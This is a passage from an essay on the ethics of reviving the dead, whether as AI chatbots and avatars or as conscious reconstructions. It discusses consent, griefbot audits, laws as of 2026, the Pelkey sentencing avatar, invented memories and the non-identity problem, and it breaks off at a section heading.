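- Strangers published synthetic videos of the Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang in 2024. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and asked for the video's removal.

Vlahos and Bommer clearly agreed to have imitations of themselves made, but neither could foresee every later change of software or owner. Bommer's consent also could not settle what his wife wanted.

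To find out how companies handle these questions, Shi and DiFranzo audited 93 products, last checking the list in April 2026. They read pages anyone could see without an account, such as terms of service and help pages. They called information "thin" if it was absent, ambiguous or too generic for an outsider to work out the process.

| Information coded as thin | Services for dead people (53) | Services for dead pets (17) | Persona and cloning tools (23) | All (93) |
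|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent or authority to create | 51 | 17 | 14 | 82 |
| How to object | 49 | 15 | 18 | 82 |
| Deletion or export | 45 | 12 | 20 | 77 |
| Which words come from real records | 19 | 6 | 19 | 44 |

The count of 82 for consent is broad. It includes services that did not explain how they handle family disagreements, and all 24 static memorials, which cannot hold a conversation. A narrower count is based on how services check their right to represent someone. It comes to 65, made up of 53 products that relied on the uploader's word and 12 that left the matter unclear. Only 14 emphasised recordings or profiles that people had made of themselves.

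One person did nearly all the coding. The searches were mainly in English, so the figures do not describe the Chinese market. Public pages may also omit safeguards that work well in private. After Shi and DiFranzo removed 20 products they were less sure about, consent information was still thin for 64 of the remaining 73. The audit is good evidence that outsiders usually cannot check whether a dead person agreed, but it does not show how often companies ignore a refusal.

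Shi and DiFranzo conclude that consent is only the first step in establishing authority over an imitation. Someone has to keep making decisions for a chatbot for as long as it runs. A conscious reconstructed person could make her own decisions once awake, so the original person's permission matters most for what the revivers do before then, such as reading the original's diaries or choosing how many copies to make. That permission cannot cover everything they might read, because the original's inbox also contains other people's letters. Shi and DiFranzo would let people whose records go into an imitation ask for a review, but would not give each of them a veto.

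### What the law allowed a person to forbid in 2026

The laws discussed here deal with likenesses and data, and were not written for conscious revival. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) quotes the Harvard legal scholar Leah Plunkett, who calls the American position "deeply unsettled terrain" even for imitations. In September 2026 an Arizona appeals court overturned the sentence of Christopher Pelkey's killer because the trial judge had relied on the avatar of Pelkey. The ruling protected the defendant but did not give anyone a right to refuse an avatar of themselves.

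Privacy laws generally stop at death. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) finds that this leaves much for companies to decide. In its small test, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person and the companion app Replika agreed. Ars Technica's *How to draft a will to avoid becoming an AI ghost* reports that writing "no AI resurrections" into a will is complicated and that survivors may not honour it.

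*The Law of Digital Resurrection* (Haneman, 2025) argues for a digital right to be dead, which would let the dead have their data deleted instead of letting a will control what others make from it. *When the Dead Text Back* (Peacock, 2025) explains that a representative would exercise this right within twelve months. Many American states let users name someone to manage their accounts after death. If neither this choice nor a will settles the matter, the company's terms of service apply. Most Americans die without a will.

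Deleting a person's data is easier to enforce than banning every possible use of it, though letters in a relative's drawer would survive. Deletion also makes a refusal final. If Ruth had her data deleted in 2027 to stop people making chatbots of her, she could unintentionally destroy what revivers would need in 2400.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) protects only people whose likeness has commercial value. For 70 years after such a person's death, anyone who puts a realistic digital replica of them in a film or sound recording without consent owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for news, satire, scholarship and biographical works. The right is property, so an actor can leave it by will or trust to somebody who will refuse every offer. Otherwise it passes to close family, who may consent. The law does not cover a private chatbot that only writes text. New York's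 protection against computer-generated performances is similarly narrow. Bartholomew notes in *A Right to Be Left Dead* that it applies to people who regularly act, sing, dance or play an instrument.

In China, the Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take action over misuse of their name, image or privacy. Draft rules of April 2026 would go further by forbidding digital humans with a specific person's identifiable traits unless that person consents, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (2026). It is unclear who would consent for the dead. The news site gentic.news reports that the rules require family consent, but a legal commentary, CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), mentions no such requirement. Consultation closed on 6 May, and the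 regulator then began processing the responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *cybersecurity regulation in administrative measures for digital virtual human information services* (2026).

A lawyer in National Magazine complains that Canadians can give binding instructions about their organs but not about their face or voice. Four provinces and territories have laws that give a dead person's accounts and photographs to the executor, but these laws don't limit what anyone builds from them. Federal privacy law exempts personal and domestic uses, so a widow who makes a private chatbot of her husband breaks no clear rule, even if he had told her not to. The lawyer proposes a national register where people could refuse in advance to be recreated. If someone never registered a wish, their next of kin would have to decide according to what the person would have wanted.

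## May people who left no instruction be revived?

Almost nobody who has died left an instruction about revival, because hardly anyone had heard of the idea. Agnes, an invented example, was a weaver who died in England in 1380. A court roll records that she once paid a fine for selling weak ale, and her bones are still in the churchyard. Her revivers could claim presumed consent, treating her silence as a yes because most people in her position would supposedly agree. They could claim hypothetical consent, meaning that Agnes herself would have agreed if someone had explained the offer properly. Or they could say that they don't need consent, because they are rescuing her as doctors rescue an unconscious patient.

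### Treating silence as a yes

The best-known use of presumed consent is opt-out organ donation, under which surgeons may take a dead person's organs unless that person registered an objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs*, defenders of opt-out donation argue that it follows the wishes of more of the dead, because many people want to donate but never get round to signing up. The entry objects that silence doesn't currently count as a refusal, since nearly every country already lets surgeons take organs from people who said nothing, as long as the family agrees or does not refuse.

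Veatch and Ross, whom the entry cites, object that an unwanted organ removal is worse than a missed donation, because a person can forbid surgeons to remove her organs but can't demand that they remove them. By the same reasoning, waking Agnes against her will would be worse than leaving her dead when she would have liked to live. Critics reply that the living have to do something with a corpse whether or not anyone consented, and that doctors treat unconscious patients even though some of those patients would have refused. The point about corpses doesn't carry over to revival, since nobody has to do anything with a court roll, and the point about patients is an appeal to rescue.

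Organ donation also differs from revival in who benefits. Surgeons who know nothing about a donor's wishes still have a reason to act if a patient will die without a kidney, whereas the main beneficiary of Agnes's revival would be Agnes. A man who ignores a donor register has also had a chance to object, which Agnes never had, and some philosophers therefore treat his silence as a form of actual consent. Kroon (2016), in *Posthumous Donation and Consent*, finds the arguments for presumed consent inadequate as they stand, even for donation.

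The use of a dead partner's sperm or eggs is a closer comparison, because it also creates a life. For *Posthumous gamete retrieval and reproduction* (2014), Hans surveyed 2,064 Americans by telephone, asking them to imagine dying early and leaving a spouse who wanted to have a child with them. Among those aged 18 to 44, 70% of men and 58% of women would want the spouse to be able to use their sperm or eggs. Hans concludes that presuming consent would honour the wishes of the dead more often than presuming refusal, about three times as often for men and twice as often for women. Most men who die at that age die suddenly, so a rule that requires written consent excludes nearly all of them. But *posthumous conception and prior consent* (2018) asks whether it is ethical to honour the majority's wishes if doing so overrides those of men who did not want to father children after death.

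A further difficulty is that people may want something and still want to be asked. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine cites a survey in which only about half of the public supported posthumous reproduction, and most supporters thought it required prior consent. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent anyone borrowing it without asking.

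Majorities also vary by place. In *Attitudes toward posthumous assisted reproduction in China*, 40% of the men and 52% of the women chose posthumous reproduction for their embryos over destruction or donation to research. The Chinese and American questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a presumption that suits most American men might be wrong for most of these Chinese men. Asking the family is of limited help. Hektoen International (2023) reports that partners correctly predicted each other's wishes about posthumous reproduction around 75% of the time. Guessing "yes" for every young man in Hans's survey would have been right 70% of the time.

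European laws on reproduction after death mostly do not presume the dead man's consent. *Posthumous assisted reproduction and post-mortem paternity* (Raimondi, Giardina and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of eight countries on using a couple's frozen embryos after the man's death. France forbids it, and the other seven allow it, most of them only if he agreed in writing to that particular use, though Italy and Portugal can rely on his consent to the fertility treatment itself. These laws also have a child to consider, and the dead father will never live with the result. Agnes would live with the result of her revival, so wrongly reviving her, or wrongly declining to, would matter more to her than a mistake about his embryos matters to a dead man.

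### What would Agnes have said?

Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent by comparing three unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. The first would have agreed to it. The second is a Christian Scientist whose religion, in Enoch's example, forbids it. The third would have refused only because he is terrified of needles. All three would be better off alive, but it seems worse to treat the Christian Scientist than either of the others. Enoch explains this by saying that her faith is part of who she is, whereas the third patient may wish he could be rid of his fear.

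Enoch separates two reasons for respecting people's choices: people should be able to live by their deepest commitments, and they should have the last word on matters that are theirs to decide. He illustrates the second with a daughter who won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but whether to put it on his food is still his decision. Hypothetical consent can show that an act fits a person's commitments, but it can't replace a decision that was hers to make. Enoch thinks having the last word matters less when a patient is unconscious and can't decide anything, which suggests that revivers might sometimes act without actual consent, provided they know enough about the person.

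It might be permissible to revive some of the recent dead who left no instruction. In *How to bring back the dead*, the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan describes his father, an agnostic who died of heart failure after four earlier heart attacks. Istvan is certain that his father wanted to live longer if his health could be improved. This is evidence about one man's wishes, but it doesn't establish that he would have wanted to be revived. Wanting another ten years with one's family is different from wanting to wake up in 2200, after they have died.

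It isn't even clear which version of Agnes the revivers should imagine asking. If they imagine asking her as she was in 1380, she might take the offer for witchcraft, or for the resurrection the Church had promised her, and her answer would be about something they are not offering. If they first imagine teaching her about computers, brains and six centuries of history, she may lose some of the beliefs that would have decided her answer. Enoch is unsure what to say about a similar case, suggested by Sarah Moss, in which a believer would have lost his faith had he been conscious.

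Revivers could ask instead whether the offer fits what mattered most to Agnes, as she would have put it. If she lived in the hope of joining her dead children in heaven, bringing her back to a city of strangers might go against her deepest commitment, whereas a fear of unfamiliar machines would be more like the fear of needles. But revivers can't tell from the fine for weak ale whether she had that hope or that fear. They would have to rely on what English villagers of her time generally believed, and so would still be presuming consent, only generalising from a smaller group of people.

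A superintelligence might propose building a model of Agnes and asking it whether she would consent to being revived. A crude model's answer would only reflect the guesses used to build it. A model good enough to give her own answer might well be conscious, in which case the revivers would have woken her before learning whether they may.

The question is harder still for the many people who died in early childhood, before they had formed any commitments about how to live. *Ethical and Legal Considerations in Posthumous Oocyte Retrieval for Minor Girls* describes a modern version of the problem, in which a girl dies as a minor and so could not have left valid consent or binding instructions about having children. Doctors treating a newborn usually ask what would be best for the child, because there is no earlier choice to reconstruct. Revivers could do the same for a baby who died in 1380,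 relying on the value of the life they could give her rather than on what she would have said.

### Is revival a rescue?

*Resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem* argues for rescue by imagining three girls. One is in intensive care when her heart stops, another is frozen in liquid nitrogen, and the third died in 1930, leaving only a few bones. The right technology would bring back each of them. The essay favors reviving all three, because the value of saving a life "should not expire with time".

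The passing of time does seem irrelevant in itself, but the cases differ in other ways. The frozen girl is presumably in the tank because she or her parents arranged it, so some of the appeal of her case comes from consent. Doctors in intensive care know from long experience that most people they resuscitate want to live, while revivers would have no former patients to ask. The girl in intensive care wakes up with her parents beside her, but the girl from 1930 may find that everyone she knew is dead. Nobody doubts that the girl in intensive care is the one who wakes up, whereas revivers with only a few bones to go on would have to invent nearly all of the 1930 girl's mind, and they would not have rescued her if the result were a new person.

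The analogy works best for someone who died recently and unwillingly and left rich traces, such as a woman of thirty killed in a car crash whose husband and children are still alive. It would also limit what the revivers may do. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient without consent should do only what can't wait until she can decide for herself. Revivers who appeal to rescue could likewise wake the woman and care for her, but that appeal wouldn't justify making ten copies of her or publishing her memories.

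### What people think about silence

The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki has tested how much a dead person's wishes affect what the public will accept. In August 2023 he surveyed 222 American adults online. They read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures, but they don't know what she would have thought. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, then rated it again assuming Catherine's parents agreed. They also said whether they would agree if they were Catherine, and if they were her parents. Iwasaki then told a randomly chosen half that Catherine had agreed to such a recreation while alive and the rest that she had refused, and asked everyone again.

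| Situation | Unacceptable, or would disagree | Neutral | Acceptable, or would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes unknown | 76.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Wishes unknown, parents agree | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| Participant in Catherine's place | 58.6% | 13.5% | 27.9% |
| Participant as Catherine's parent | 66.2% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Catherine had refused | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Catherine had agreed | 25.4% | 16.7% | 57.9% |

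Ratings were about two points higher among people who learned that Catherine had agreed than among those who learned that she had refused. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) also reports that around 40% did not find any digital resurrection acceptable even with consent, though this figure includes neutral responses. The study was small, used only one story, and lacked a control group that learned nothing new about Catherine, so it can't separate the effect of her agreeing from the effect of her refusing.

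Iwasaki tentatively recommends an opt-in rule, under which companies may imitate only people who agreed while alive. He reasons that recording a wish takes effort, so people with weak feelings will keep the default. Under an opt-out rule, companies would therefore imitate some people who mildly disliked the idea. If most people object, an opt-in rule also means that fewer people have to record a wish. Iwasaki acknowledges that a default can itself change what people prefer.

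These answers are weak evidence about revival. An imitation of Catherine would comfort her friends without benefiting her, whereas a successful revival would give her back her life. As with a "do not bot me" clause, someone's view on imitation needn't match their view on revival. Some participants may also have pictured a conscious android, since the story leaves this open. There seems to be no published survey of whether people would want to be revived from their traces, and even a good one would only cover people who are alive now.

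Iwasaki also assumes that people can express a wish if they care enough. Agnes could not have done so however much she cared. Among people like her, an opt-in rule revives nobody and an opt-out rule revives everybody, so choosing a default means choosing for all of them.

### Counting the willing and the unwilling

Suppose revivers can bring back the original people but can't tell which of them would object. A share *p* would. Each willing person gains a benefit *B*, and each unwilling person suffers a wrong *W*. Leaving someone dead counts as zero. If benefits to some people can make up for wrongs to others, the result per person revived is

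(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *W*

which is positive when *p* is less than *B* / (*B* + *W*).

Suppose there are 1,000 people and *B* is 1. Veatch and Ross hold that acting in error is the worse mistake, so let *W* be 3. If a fifth of the people would object, the benefits come to 800 and the wrongs to 600, a balance of +200. If 60% would object, close to the share who rejected an imitation of themselves in Iwasaki's survey, the balance is −1,400. If anyone who doesn't want the new life can end it safely and painlessly, *W* might fall to 0.5. It wouldn't fall to zero, because the revivers would still have woken these people without asking and put them through a second death.

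| Who can use the way out | Average wrong to an unwilling person | Balance if 20% object | Balance if 60% object | Revival does more good than harm if fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | +200 | −1,400 | 25% object |
| Half of the unwilling | 1.75 | +450 | −650 | 36% object |
| All of the unwilling | 0.5 | +700 | +100 | 67% object |

A safe way to die again can therefore reverse the answer, but only if the people who need it can bring themselves to use it. If Agnes believes that killing herself would send her to hell, the option might not help her at all, and it could add a temptation that frightens her.

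All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much worse *W* is than *B*. Some readers will reject the sum because they think no number of grateful people can excuse forcing life on somebody who didn't want it. But emergency doctors already accept that they will sometimes save a patient who would have refused, so it is hard to maintain that even a tiny risk of this rules out acting. Revivers also don't have to treat all the dead alike. A young man who drowned while swimming for shore probably wanted to live. Even if so many of the dead would object that it would be wrong to revive everybody, the share of objectors may be smaller among people like him.

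### Waiting while the traces last

Revivers, unlike emergency doctors, can wait as long as the traces survive, and Agnes, who has been dead for 700 years, won't notice another 200. Meanwhile they could revive people who had asked for it, learn how many of them are glad, and improve the reconstructions. The volunteers' answers would be an imperfect guide, because people who sign up for revival are probably keener on it than people who never thought about it.

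Several of the countries that Raimondi and colleagues studied make a widow wait six to twelve months before using the embryos, partly so that she doesn't decide in the worst of her grief. Revivers under pressure from mourners could adopt a similar waiting period. Dutch law, however, requires clinics to destroy a dead person's reproductive material unless he left written permission to keep and use it, which makes waiting impossible. A similar rule requiring the destruction of letters and recordings would prevent wanted revivals as well as unwanted ones.

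Waiting still has drawbacks. Paper rots, DNA breaks down, and people who remember the dead die themselves. A war could destroy the archive. Mourners who hoped to see someone again will die first. Storage may also go against people's wishes, since about half of the Facebook users surveyed in Japan, the United States and France wanted their information deleted after their death. Waiting two more centuries could make it safer to revive Agnes and easier to let her leave, but the revivers may never learn more about what she wanted, and they probably still wouldn't have her consent.

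### Can the revived person settle it by approving?

Revivers may hope for ratification, meaning the reconstructed person's later approval. If Agnes wakes up and thanks them, it seems odd to keep worrying about whether she agreed. But Enoch doubts that later approval explains why consent matters. Even if the Christian Scientist is perfectly happy about her transfusion afterwards, he finds treating her more troubling than treating the man who feared needles.

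Agnes's traces contain nothing about whether she would welcome a second life, so the revivers, unlike surgeons, would have to fill in their patient's opinion themselves. Suppose they could construct a hundred minds that fit the court roll and the bones equally well, and that sixty of these would be grateful and forty horrified. If the revivers choose one of the sixty to wake, she will thank them sincerely, but her thanks would result from their choice and would be no evidence of what the woman who died in 1380 would have wanted.

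*Resurrecting all humans ever lived* suggests that when people don't want to be alive, revivers could "repair their will to live", but should do so only with the person's consent. A repair made before she wakes can't have her consent, and even if well meant, it would produce her later approval. If the revivers wait until she wakes, she would have to choose freely while depending on them for everything.

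The revived woman's approval would mean more if the revivers had settled how to build her before they knew what she would say, if outsiders could check that they had neither adjusted her attitude nor discarded versions that objected, and if she could refuse without losing their care. She could then validly agree to go on living. Her agreement would permit what the revivers do from then on, but they would still have woken her without permission. If she is a new person with Agnes's memories, she can speak only for herself, not for Agnes.

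## Does an inaccurate or altered reconstruction wrong the dead?

Even a woman who gladly agreed to revival could complain that the revivers got her wrong. They may have guessed about a part of her life for which they lacked evidence, relied on a widower who wished she had been sweeter, or known what she was like and deliberately changed it. People who use chatbots and avatars of the dead already face similar problems.

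### Guesses that fill a gap

*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman in China who showed an old photograph to a chatbot imitating her dead grandmother. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this. "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot", she wondered, or had the program invented it? Li and Lan interviewed 26 people who had each talked to such a chatbot for at least a month. Seventeen of them had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot that anyone can instruct to play a dead relative.

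Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, named this problem "mnemonic distortion" in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published on 3 November 2026 and quoted at length in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026). It happens when a chatbot's false statements about a dead person become part of how the living remember them. Ward traces it to "boundary conflation", in which sentences based on the dead person's messages and sentences the program made up appear in the same voice on the same screen. She compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of it matches what you know, so you trust the rest, including passages the biographer invented without marking them.

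Ward thinks mourners are especially vulnerable to being misled. People overestimate the accuracy of language models and place too much trust in sources that respond to them, and grief can cloud mourners' judgement. Mourners who want only company are still at risk, because someone who asks a simulated father about today's news forms a belief about what he would have thought.

The interviews only partly support Ward's account. The woman with the scarf was suspicious, so she had not simply absorbed the story. Li and Lan recruited people online, which probably attracted enthusiasts, and they did not check anyone's memories against records. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment that gives better evidence of cause and effect. When a chatbot introduced small errors into conversations, users formed more false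 memories and kept fewer correct ones. The experiment was not about grief, but there is no obvious reason mourners would be more resistant.

An invented memory most clearly harms the granddaughter, who becomes less able to tell what her grandmother was really like. It is less clear that the grandmother is wronged. If Boonin is right that frustrating a person's desires can harm them after death, a false story harms her only if she wanted people to remember her accurately in that respect. She would hardly have minded an invented detail about a scarf, but she might have minded a great deal if the chatbot had invented an affair. Blame also depends on how much care the company took. Ward argues that the risk comes from how companies design these systems, so a company that could mark its program's guesses but doesn't is more to blame than one that designed its system carefully and still produced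 a mistake.

### A gentler father

Another woman Li and Lan interviewed had a stubborn and sometimes stern father. She said she would gradually forget that side of him because "I don't want my father to become like that." She also corrected the chatbot when it sounded wrong, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She was therefore making the chatbot sound more like her father while leaving out part of his character. A man in the study explained away memory lapses in the chatbot of his uncle by saying that his uncle was old and would naturally forget things.

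Leaving something out doesn't always wrong the dead. The woman with the scarf kept family secrets from her chatbot, citing an old saying that family shame should not be spread, and her grandmother would probably have approved. The stern father is a harder case. If he regretted his temper, he might be glad for his daughter to forget it. But if he thought strictness was part of raising her well, a softer reconstruction erases something he stood for, and he has a stronger complaint than the grandmother has about the scarf.

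A 24-year-old woman felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the chatbot of her grandmother felt like being forgiven, and she said it helped even though she knew it wasn't real. It is hard to object to this, since she deceived neither herself nor anyone else. Apparent forgiveness from a dead person is more troubling when other people act on it.

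### The statement in Christopher Pelkey's name

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the avatar first said it was a "version" of Pelkey recreated through AI, but it also called the video "a true representation" of him. It told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

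The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of his killer. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years; prosecutors had asked for nine years.

Wales later told a panel at Harvard that she had deliberately left out any line forgiving Horcasitas because she didn't know whether her brother would have forgiven him, O’Grady reports. She also wanted the maximum sentence but did not make the avatar ask for it. Her script described a general belief in forgiveness, and the judge took it as forgiveness of a particular man. Although Wales tried hard not to give her brother views he might not have held, she could not control what a listener would infer from words that seemed to be his.

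The video had serious defenders. According to Good Morning America, Wales told the television station KNXV that family and friends agreed it captured how her brother would have thought. On appeal, the state argued that it was reliable because the siblings were close and because it matched something Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read out in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from any other video at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, told NPR in *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) that she saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because there was no jury. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the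 judge, and that a family has only a couple of hours to convey 37 years of life.

The appeals court that overturned the sentence thought the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice, and held that no disclaimer could fix this. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the Harvard panel, objected that anyone who scripts another person ignores that "nobody is ever completely predictable."

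The court has the better argument about attribution, though it admitted that it could not tell exactly how the video affected the sentence. Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, where the judge will hear a sister describing her brother and can consider how well she knew him. The court did not decide whether the video wronged Pelkey. It may have done him a service if he would have forgiven his killer, but otherwise it made him appear to give up a grievance that only he had the right to give up.

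### Does dignity add anything?

Most of these complaints are about truth. Spitale and Germani also appeal to dignity, and repeat a warning that users could make the dead perform digital "puppetry". Suppose a man instructs a chatbot of his dead ex-wife to beg him for forgiveness every evening. He knows it is fiction and nobody else sees it, so nobody acquires a false belief about her. He still seems to treat her with contempt, and an interest in truthful representation can't explain why that is wrong. An appeal to dignity can explain it, although someone who agrees with Taylor that the dead have no rights would say the man is only showing his own bad character.

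Dignity gives little further reason to think the dead person was wronged in the scarf story, since an honest guess shows no contempt. The same is true of the stern father, whose daughter softened his reconstruction out of love. Dignity would matter more if a family reconstructed a gay son as straight because they were ashamed of him.

Spitale and Germani mention possible safeguards, including limiting an avatar to words the person actually recorded, giving the family a veto, and labelling the avatar as a simulation. Recorded words can still mislead if someone selects them carefully, and a veto gives control to the people most likely to want the dead person to seem gentler than they were. Labels should help outsiders but may do less for mourners. Pinter and Brubaker (2026) asked 16 people to try chatbots that spoke as a dead person and others that spoke about one. Participants often ignored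 the difference and tried to talk to the dead person anyway.

### Biographers and actors also get people wrong

Biographers guess at motives, actors invent gestures, and eulogists leave out faults. Ward accepts that ordinary memory is unreliable too, and that hearing a sibling's version of events can change how someone remembers a parent. If none of this wrongs the dead, it may seem unfair to single out chatbots for being inaccurate.

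Readers know a biography is the biographer's account, and another biographer can challenge it by citing the subject's letters. Audiences likewise know that an actor is acting, and the AI performance of Val Kilmer shows him playing a part, so it doesn't attribute the character's opinions to him. A chatbot, by contrast, speaks as the dead person on any subject, often in private and for months, and nobody else checks what it tells a granddaughter. These are differences of degree, since a widow who burns her husband's letters and then writes a flattering memoir may mislead more people than a well-labelled chatbot would. The comparison shows that inaccuracy alone doesn't wrong the dead, but it doesn't excuse attributing invented statements to them without labelling them as invented.

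### When the error is someone's own memory

Anna's revivers rebuilt her from the diary she had asked her brother to burn. Suppose the diary has a three-year gap, after which she writes about her brother much more coldly. The revivers guess that he hit her, and the woman who wakes up remembers the blow. In fact they had quarrelled about money. The woman can't check the story against her own memory, as the granddaughter could with the chatbot's story, because her memory contains the mistake.

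ScienceBlog describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Lucy Osler in which a man with Alzheimer's relies on a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. If the chatbot adds a museum that doesn't exist, he might come to remember visiting it. A reconstructed person would similarly depend on her revivers for her whole past.

If the woman is Anna, the revivers have turned her against a brother she may have loved, and she feels the effects, so even Taylor could count this as a harm. If she is somebody new, the false memory hurts her in the same way and also misrepresents Anna, through a sincere witness whom historians would find persuasive. In either case the brother is falsely accused of violence. Nobody has revived him, so he can't defend himself, and whether he is wronged depends on the disputed arguments about posthumous harm.

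Living people also misremember their brothers, but nobody chooses their mistakes for them, whereas the revivers chose Anna's and could have invented less. They have to guess at traits the records don't settle, because a mind can't work without some level of patience or some sense of humour, but it can work without a memory of one particular summer. People forget most of their days, and a gap would mislead Anna less than a fabricated quarrel. If filling only the necessary gaps would leave almost nothing of her, the revivers should conclude that they don't have enough to bring her back.

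A resurrection simulation complicates disclosure, because the revivers would not have written the memories one by one. They could still run many histories that fit the evidence and compare them. If Anna's brother hits her in only 12 of 100 histories, and those 100 are a fair sample, her memory of being hit is probably false.

The revivers should tell her soon after she wakes that they rebuilt her and that some of her memories and traits are guesses. They can keep a detailed record for her to consult, since hearing about every doubtful memory at once might make her distrust her whole life. But they should tell her about some guesses without waiting for her to ask. She needs to know that her memory of the blow is a guess before she publicly accuses her brother, and so do any historians who plan to quote her. Disclosure won't undo all the damage, because a memory may still hurt after she learns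 that it is false. That is a reason to invent fewer memories, but it doesn't justify hiding those already invented.

### Removing trauma, prejudice or cruelty

Revivers who deliberately change a person can't blame missing evidence, though their motives may be kind. Suppose a soldier died in 1918 after months of terror in the trenches. The revivers could keep his memories intact and reduce the terror they cause, or they could delete his memories of the war. Deleting them would leave him wondering what had happened to his friends. Reducing the terror is more like treatment, and the revivers can usually wait until he is awake and ask him. If he would wake too distressed to answer, they might reduce it beforehand, as doctors sedate a patient in agony, provided that they tell him later and can reverse it.

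Turchin's plan to skip unbearable suffering in the simulation and fill in only its after-effects need not falsify anything. If those after-effects include a memory of the pain, the soldier will correctly remember something that happened in 1918 without anyone having to feel it again.

Revivers have less reason to remove a prejudice before waking someone. A man who despised his Jewish neighbours in 1850 might change his mind after meeting people and hearing arguments, as living people sometimes do. Removing his contempt before he wakes takes away his chance to reject it himself. It could also mislead the neighbours' descendants into thinking he had always been decent. The revivers could prevent this by announcing exactly what they had changed, but they would still have rewritten his convictions without asking him. In this case, dignity does give an objection beyond the interest in truthful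 representation.

A murderer's cruelty is more urgent, because other people could get hurt while the revivers wait for him to change. Removing it wouldn't necessarily make him someone else. A murderer who becomes gentle over thirty years in prison is still the man who committed the murder. A brain injury can change a man's character suddenly, and his family usually still treat him as the same person, even if they say he isn't himself. But a prisoner reforms partly through his own experiences and choices, whereas the revivers would make the change for him. If cruelty had also shaped his marriage, his friendships and his sense of humour, removing it could mean replacing so much of him that it would be hard to say he had come back.

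Revivers might alter a murderer so that he feels remorse. If he is still the same man, his victims' families may hear a sincere apology, but the revivers will have produced the remorse. If he is somebody new, the revivers have created an innocent man who remembers committing murder, and the actual murderer has neither returned nor repented. Deleting the memories as well would spare the new man from feeling guilty, but then he couldn't tell the families anything about what happened.

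The revivers could instead wake the murderer unchanged, somewhere he can't hurt anyone, and offer him treatment, which he might refuse. If they can't keep other people safe from him, it would be more honest to leave him dead than to build a gentler man and tell the families that the murderer has come back and reformed.

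## Can a person be wronged by being brought into existence again?

Even if the revivers had permission, invented as little as they could and altered nothing, the woman who wakes may object that they should not have woken anyone. Her complaint is like a patient's against her rescuers if she is the original person, and more like a daughter's against her parents for having her if she is somebody new. The second complaint raises a puzzle that philosophers have argued about since the 1980s.

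### Parfit's puzzle

Derek Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. The child gets a poor start in life, and most people think she should have waited. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg. Her actual child has a life worth living and would not have existed if she had waited, so it is hard to see how she made things worse for him.

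This is the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying whom an act wrongs when its supposed victim would not exist without it. It troubles anyone who holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* includes a harsher case from Gregory Kavka. A couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Without the contract, they would have conceived at another moment and had a different child. If the slave's life is still worth living, the couple seem not to have harmed the child, yet Kavka calls their act outrageous.

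Suppose Anna's revivers are in a hurry and use a rough method. The woman who wakes has frequent migraines, which ten more years of work would have prevented. McMahan (2001), in *Wrongful Life*, compares two physicians who make similar negligent mistakes. One wrongly assures a couple that they carry no genetic defect, and they conceive a child with a cognitive impairment. A proper test would have led them to have a different child. The other misses a treatable defect in an existing fetus. Only the second physician's mistake leaves a child worse off than he would otherwise have been.

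If the woman with migraines is Anna, she is like that child, because more careful revivers would have brought her back without them. If she is a new person, the revivers can say that if they had waited ten years, they would have made different guesses and produced somebody else. But this excuse applies in fewer cases than it does for parents, who can't inspect a child before conceiving it, because revivers can have a complete design before they wake anyone. If they saw the migraines in the design and could have removed them by changing one setting, the woman would presumably have been the same new person without the headaches, so her complaint is as strong as Anna's.

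### Is a life worth living ever an injury?

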